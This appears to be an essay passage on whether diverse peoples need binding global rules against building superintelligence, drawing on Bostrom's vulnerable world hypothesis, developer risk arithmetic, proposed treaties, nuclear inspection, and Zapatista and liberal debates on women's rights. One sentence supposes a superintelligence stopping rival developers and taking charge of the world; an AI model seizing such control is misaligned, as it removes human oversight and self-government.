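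One reason for hope is that powerful groups have often become more willing to leave weaker ones alone as they grew richer. Rubber traders enslaved forest peoples in 1900, but Brazil later guarded a forest for one man. The United States, the richest country in the world, protects the Amish, who threaten nobody and occupy little land. If AI makes the neighbours much richer still, they will give up a smaller share of their wealth by leaving a valley alone. Others can use AI tools against these communities, but AIthropology Lab notes that communities can also use them to spot deforestation and illegal mining and to document threats. A village that can publish pictures of an invasion within the hour is harder to attack unnoticed.

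The hopeful view that communities can refuse a technology fits the Amish well, because their neighbours want little from them. It fits less well where the land is valuable. Brazil's law did not keep gold miners out of Yanomami territory, where thousands were digging in 2022, and Mexico's dialogue law has not stopped a highway.

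## Whether many worlds need rules that bind everyone

A local veto works against a mine because most of the damage happens where the mine is. If one group's superintelligence could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, leaving each people to its own choices would let the least careful group choose for all the others.

### Black balls

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black one through luck rather than care.

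Bostrom illustrates this luck with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments and confiscate glass, but the dismissed students would work out why the departments had closed, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. Sooner or later, some of the few people who want to destroy a city would do it.

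Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and motives vary so much that a few people would accept mass destruction. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false.

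Superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody wants destruction, unlike the glass bomb, which is dangerous because a few people do. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up the lead to someone who will take bigger risks. That would put the developers in the same position as Alexander's fish farmers.

Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest were in effect a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia. The EZLN called the centuries since the conquest a "long night of 500 years", and its members have more reason than most to believe that one society's inventions can end another's world.

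### Ten builders

Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each build a superintelligence, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten avoid catastrophe is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance that at least one causes a catastrophe. With 50 developers, that chance rises to about 64 percent.

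Independence means that one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. Real developers copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so their risks are probably linked. If a shared method either worked for all ten or failed for all ten, the risk that at least one fails would be 2 percent, the same as for one developer. In a less extreme case, the method has an 80 percent chance of being sound, in which case nobody fails, and a 20 percent chance of having a flaw that gives each developer a 10 percent risk. Each developer's risk is still 2 percent, but the risk that at least one fails is 13 percent.

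| Assumption about the ten developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2 percent each | 18% |
| All succeed or all fail together, with a 2 percent risk | 2% |
| A 20 percent chance of a shared flaw, which gives each a 10 percent risk | 13% |
| Independent risks, but haste raises each to 5 percent | 40% |

Variety therefore carries a risk here that it doesn't carry in farming or worship. Ten different ways of building a superintelligence would give humanity ten separate chances of disaster. Variety would help if the first failure were small enough to survive, because developers using other methods could learn from it. It would also help if the first safe superintelligence stopped the other nine developers, but then one system would have taken charge of the world.

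The villagers at the foot of Ausangate can't change any of these figures by restraining themselves, and they would bear the whole risk without having built anything.

### One no, many yeses

A pluriversal critic may still distrust a rule for all of humanity, since people who thought they knew what was best for everyone have destroyed many worlds. In *The Zapatistas and the International Circulation of Struggle*, the American economist Harry Cleaver (1998) reports that Zapatista communities preferred to avoid the "generalized imposition of common rules". Opponents of this approach pointed to the wars in Yugoslavia. Cleaver answered that the communities had not withdrawn from one another. They had helped to build the National Indigenous Congress, which linked hundreds of groups without a central committee.

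The movement slogan "one no, many yeses" suggests how a common rule and many ways of life could fit together. *One No, Many Yeses* (1998), an issue of the American radical journal Midnight Notes, covered struggles from Melanesia to South Africa. In *Ya Basta! The Masks of Chiapas*, the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein (2000) attributed the phrase to the Zapatistas but cited no speech or text. The British writer Paul Kingsnorth's later book, also titled *One No, Many Yeses*, traced the global protest movement back to Chiapas.

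Whoever coined the slogan, Marcos had expressed a similar idea by April 1996. In the EZLN's *Opening speech to American encounter* (1996), he told delegates from across the Americas that only the struggle "in favor of humanity and against neoliberalism" had brought them together, not nationality, culture or language. He also asked them not to "offer a new nightmare of a different sign", a warning against replacing one plan for everybody with another.

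Although none of these people was writing about superintelligence, a rule against building it could have the same form, because it would forbid one act and leave peoples free to farm, pray and govern themselves as they like. It would also extend a principle that the people of Ausangate already need, that nobody may destroy what another people lives by without that people's consent. On this view, the prohibition protects the pluriverse, because a developer who takes even a small risk of killing everyone violates that principle against every people at once.

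The rule would not be neutral, because people who believe that humanity's purpose is to create its successors would lose what they value most, much as a missionary loses something under a rule of tolerance. They would have to accept the loss because their project, unlike an offering to a mountain, could kill people who have no part in it.

Bostrom wants institutions that can reliably prevent the worst disasters, and says that they need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. His argument does not require a full world plan, which might decide which AI systems people could use, what those systems should value, and who should receive the wealth they create.

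### Who was at the table

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands more people soon signed.

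Anyone could sign the finished text, but that is not the same as helping to write it. The condition about public support also doesn't specify which public counts. The institute's poll surveyed about 2,000 American adults, 64 percent of whom said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. If most of humanity came to support developing it, the condition would be met even if every member of a small people objected.

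The Statement names no enforcer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed one in a draft treaty the following month. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, tracked advanced chips, and banned research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems. The drafters admitted that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist. Choosing those two countries as leaders is practical because they have most of the computing power, but other countries would be joining an agreement that two rivals had made.

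The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal on 30 November 2026 in "We need to draw a line in the sand", published by the Prime Minister's Office. He asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

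"Humans" could mean anyone in this formula, so a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI army would satisfy it. The G20 is also a small group, made up of 19 states, the European Union and the African Union. Peru is not a member, so the villagers near Ausangate would not have even their own government to represent them. The Mexican government would represent the Zapatistas, who accuse it of obstructing their journey to the capital.

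Peoples without states have helped to write global rules before. Indigenous delegates spent more than two decades working on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Under it, states should seek a people's free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. But the declaration isn't binding, and two decades would be far too long if superintelligence is a few years away. Bostrom points out that the time between seeing a danger and needing a defence may be very short. A quick temporary ban, then slower negotiations over what replaces it, would give small peoples a better chance to be heard than a permanent settlement that a few governments rushed.

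### A guard strong enough to fear

A rule against superintelligence needs somebody who can find and stop a developer that breaks it. Bostrom describes an extreme form of such policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. If the system cost 140 dollars a person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output. He calls the devices "freedom tags", a deliberately Orwellian name. He says some inventions might leave no other defence, but does not say that people should build the system.

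He repeats his earlier warning about bad singletons, calling a world government a "single point of failure". But under his hypothesis, one superpower able to impose a solution on everyone would be enough, and that superpower would be close to a singleton.

Different peoples could reasonably disagree about the same enforcement body. It might, for example, cut the risk of catastrophe from 18 percent to 2 percent but add a separate 20 percent chance that somebody captures it permanently. People in a powerful country might expect to survive its capture and lose half of what they value, so their expected loss would fall from 18 to 12 percent (2 plus half of 20). A small people whose way of life the captors would abolish has to count capture as a total loss. Its expected loss would rise from 18 to 22 percent, giving it good reason to refuse an arrangement that others find attractive.

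One remedy is to divide the power. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before a surveillance system could operate, and Buterin's scheme for AI chips uses the same idea. Another remedy is to accept a weaker body that will sometimes fail.

### What nuclear inspection achieved

The closest precedent for the weaker body is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, seal containers and check camera recordings, but they can't arrest anyone. If a state cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where the same five states have vetoes.

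In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though inspection is only part of the reason. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. There were also serious failures. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world ruler.

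The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did worse. It banned an entire class of weapons but set up no system to check for them. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme.

Whether an imperfect rule is good enough depends on how dangerous each failure is. In the example of the ten developers, a treaty that stopped eight of them would cut the risk of catastrophe from 18 percent to about 4 percent, without creating an all-powerful enforcer that someone could capture. But if each developer had a 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the remaining two would still make it 99 percent likely. People who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need nearly perfect enforcement, while those who think each project is only slightly dangerous can accept much less.

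How intrusive a ban on superintelligence would be also depends on whether building it will keep requiring scarce equipment that is easy to track. Today the strongest models need thousands of advanced chips, nearly all from one manufacturer, in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could find most of these buildings. But developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell by two-thirds every year, a project that once took 100,000 chips would take about 400 after five years. A ban that began with a few dozen data centres would then have to cover ordinary offices, and perhaps the machines that a village had bought to run its own model. The ban's purpose would still be narrow, but enforcing it would mean watching far more people.

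### A law from within

A ban on superintelligence would protect a community from outsiders, but it would not help a woman whose own community lets her husband beat her. Protecting people like her is the other main reason for wanting common rules.

The Zapatistas faced this problem before their uprising. The leaflet they handed out in January 1994 contained the Women's Revolutionary Law. CounterPunch's *Neo-Zapatismo and Me* (2023) calls it the first charter of indigenous women's rights, though most people ignored it for some time. Its ten articles gave women the right to work for a fair wage, decide how many children to have, choose their partners, go to school, and hold community office and military rank. They also made beating and rape punishable.

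The law came from inside the movement. Comandanta Susana, a Tzotzil woman, went from village to village asking women what they wanted, and the EZLN adopted the result in March 1993. According to Marcos, one man said it was a good thing his wife didn't understand Spanish, and a woman officer told him they would translate the law into every local language. Cleaver stresses that women in these communities had been unable to own land or hold public office, and that the leadership accepted rights the women themselves had demanded. On Gómez Romero's reading, Zapatista pluralism is itself an egalitarian idea of justice, so the women's demands were among the movement's own aims.

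"From within" needs qualifying, however, because the law applied to several Maya peoples at once, and the organisation that adopted it was an army, whose ranks gave women a power that few had in their villages. Major Ana María commanded the capture of San Cristóbal, although Kingsnorth describes a journalist walking past her to question Marcos. Adopting the law also didn't guarantee that husbands would obey it. The case is good evidence that people can change a tradition without outsiders imposing the change, but not that every community will have someone like Susana.

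### The right to leave

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought that liberal states often relied too much on change of this kind. In "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997), she argued that special rights for minority groups can strengthen men's control over women. Many traditions are largely about marriage, sex and the home, and the people who explain a tradition to the state are usually its older men. She wanted governments to consult women, especially younger women, before giving any group such rights.

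The political theorist Chandran Kukathas takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that groups should get no special privileges but that the state should leave them alone, even when they treat their members badly by liberal standards. He insists only that members be free to leave, as in Nozick's framework. He fears that a state with the power to correct every community would do more harm than the communities it corrected.

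History partly supports him. For more than a century, Canada took Indigenous children from their families, saying it was for their own good, and put them in boarding schools that punished them for speaking their languages. A government that wants to absorb a people can use real injustices in their villages to justify it.

Okin answered the argument about leaving in a 2002 article, pointing out that a girl with little schooling who married young may have no money, no land and nowhere to go. She also asked why a mistreated woman should have to give up her family and culture to escape when the men who mistreat her can keep both. Her objection is even stronger in an *ayllu*, because a woman who leaves also gives up the mountain.

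A third possibility is a common rule that helps people stay in their community or return to it, as an international rule did for Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique reserve in Canada. She lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a man who wasn't one, though men who married outsiders kept theirs. After her marriage ended, she had no legal right to live on the reserve. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had denied her the right to enjoy her own culture with other members of her group. The committee could not force Canada to act, but Parliament changed the law in 1985.

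Communities can use such rules too. In *Interview with Gustavo Esteva*, published by In Motion Magazine, the Mexican activist says he used human rights law against abusive officials in Oaxaca and Chiapas, and that outside observers helped shield Zapatista villages from the government. It would be hard for a community to rely on these rights against the state while denying them to its own members.

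Okin is right that the freedom to leave a community does not protect its members well enough, and Kukathas is right to fear giving the state the power to intervene. Rules against violence, forced marriage and confinement should bind every community, but a people's own courts and women's organisations should have the first chance to apply them, with an outside appeal for anyone they fail. Injustice inside a village is terrible for the people who suffer it, but it leaves time for reform and for somebody to ask for help. Giving local institutions the first chance would make no sense for superintelligence, because nobody could appeal after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

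AI could make it easier to ask for help in private. A girl of 16 whose parents have arranged her marriage might ask a chatbot whether she can legally refuse and where she could go. A village ban on chatbots would take that option away, and a shared terminal in the school would be little better, because everyone could see who was using it.
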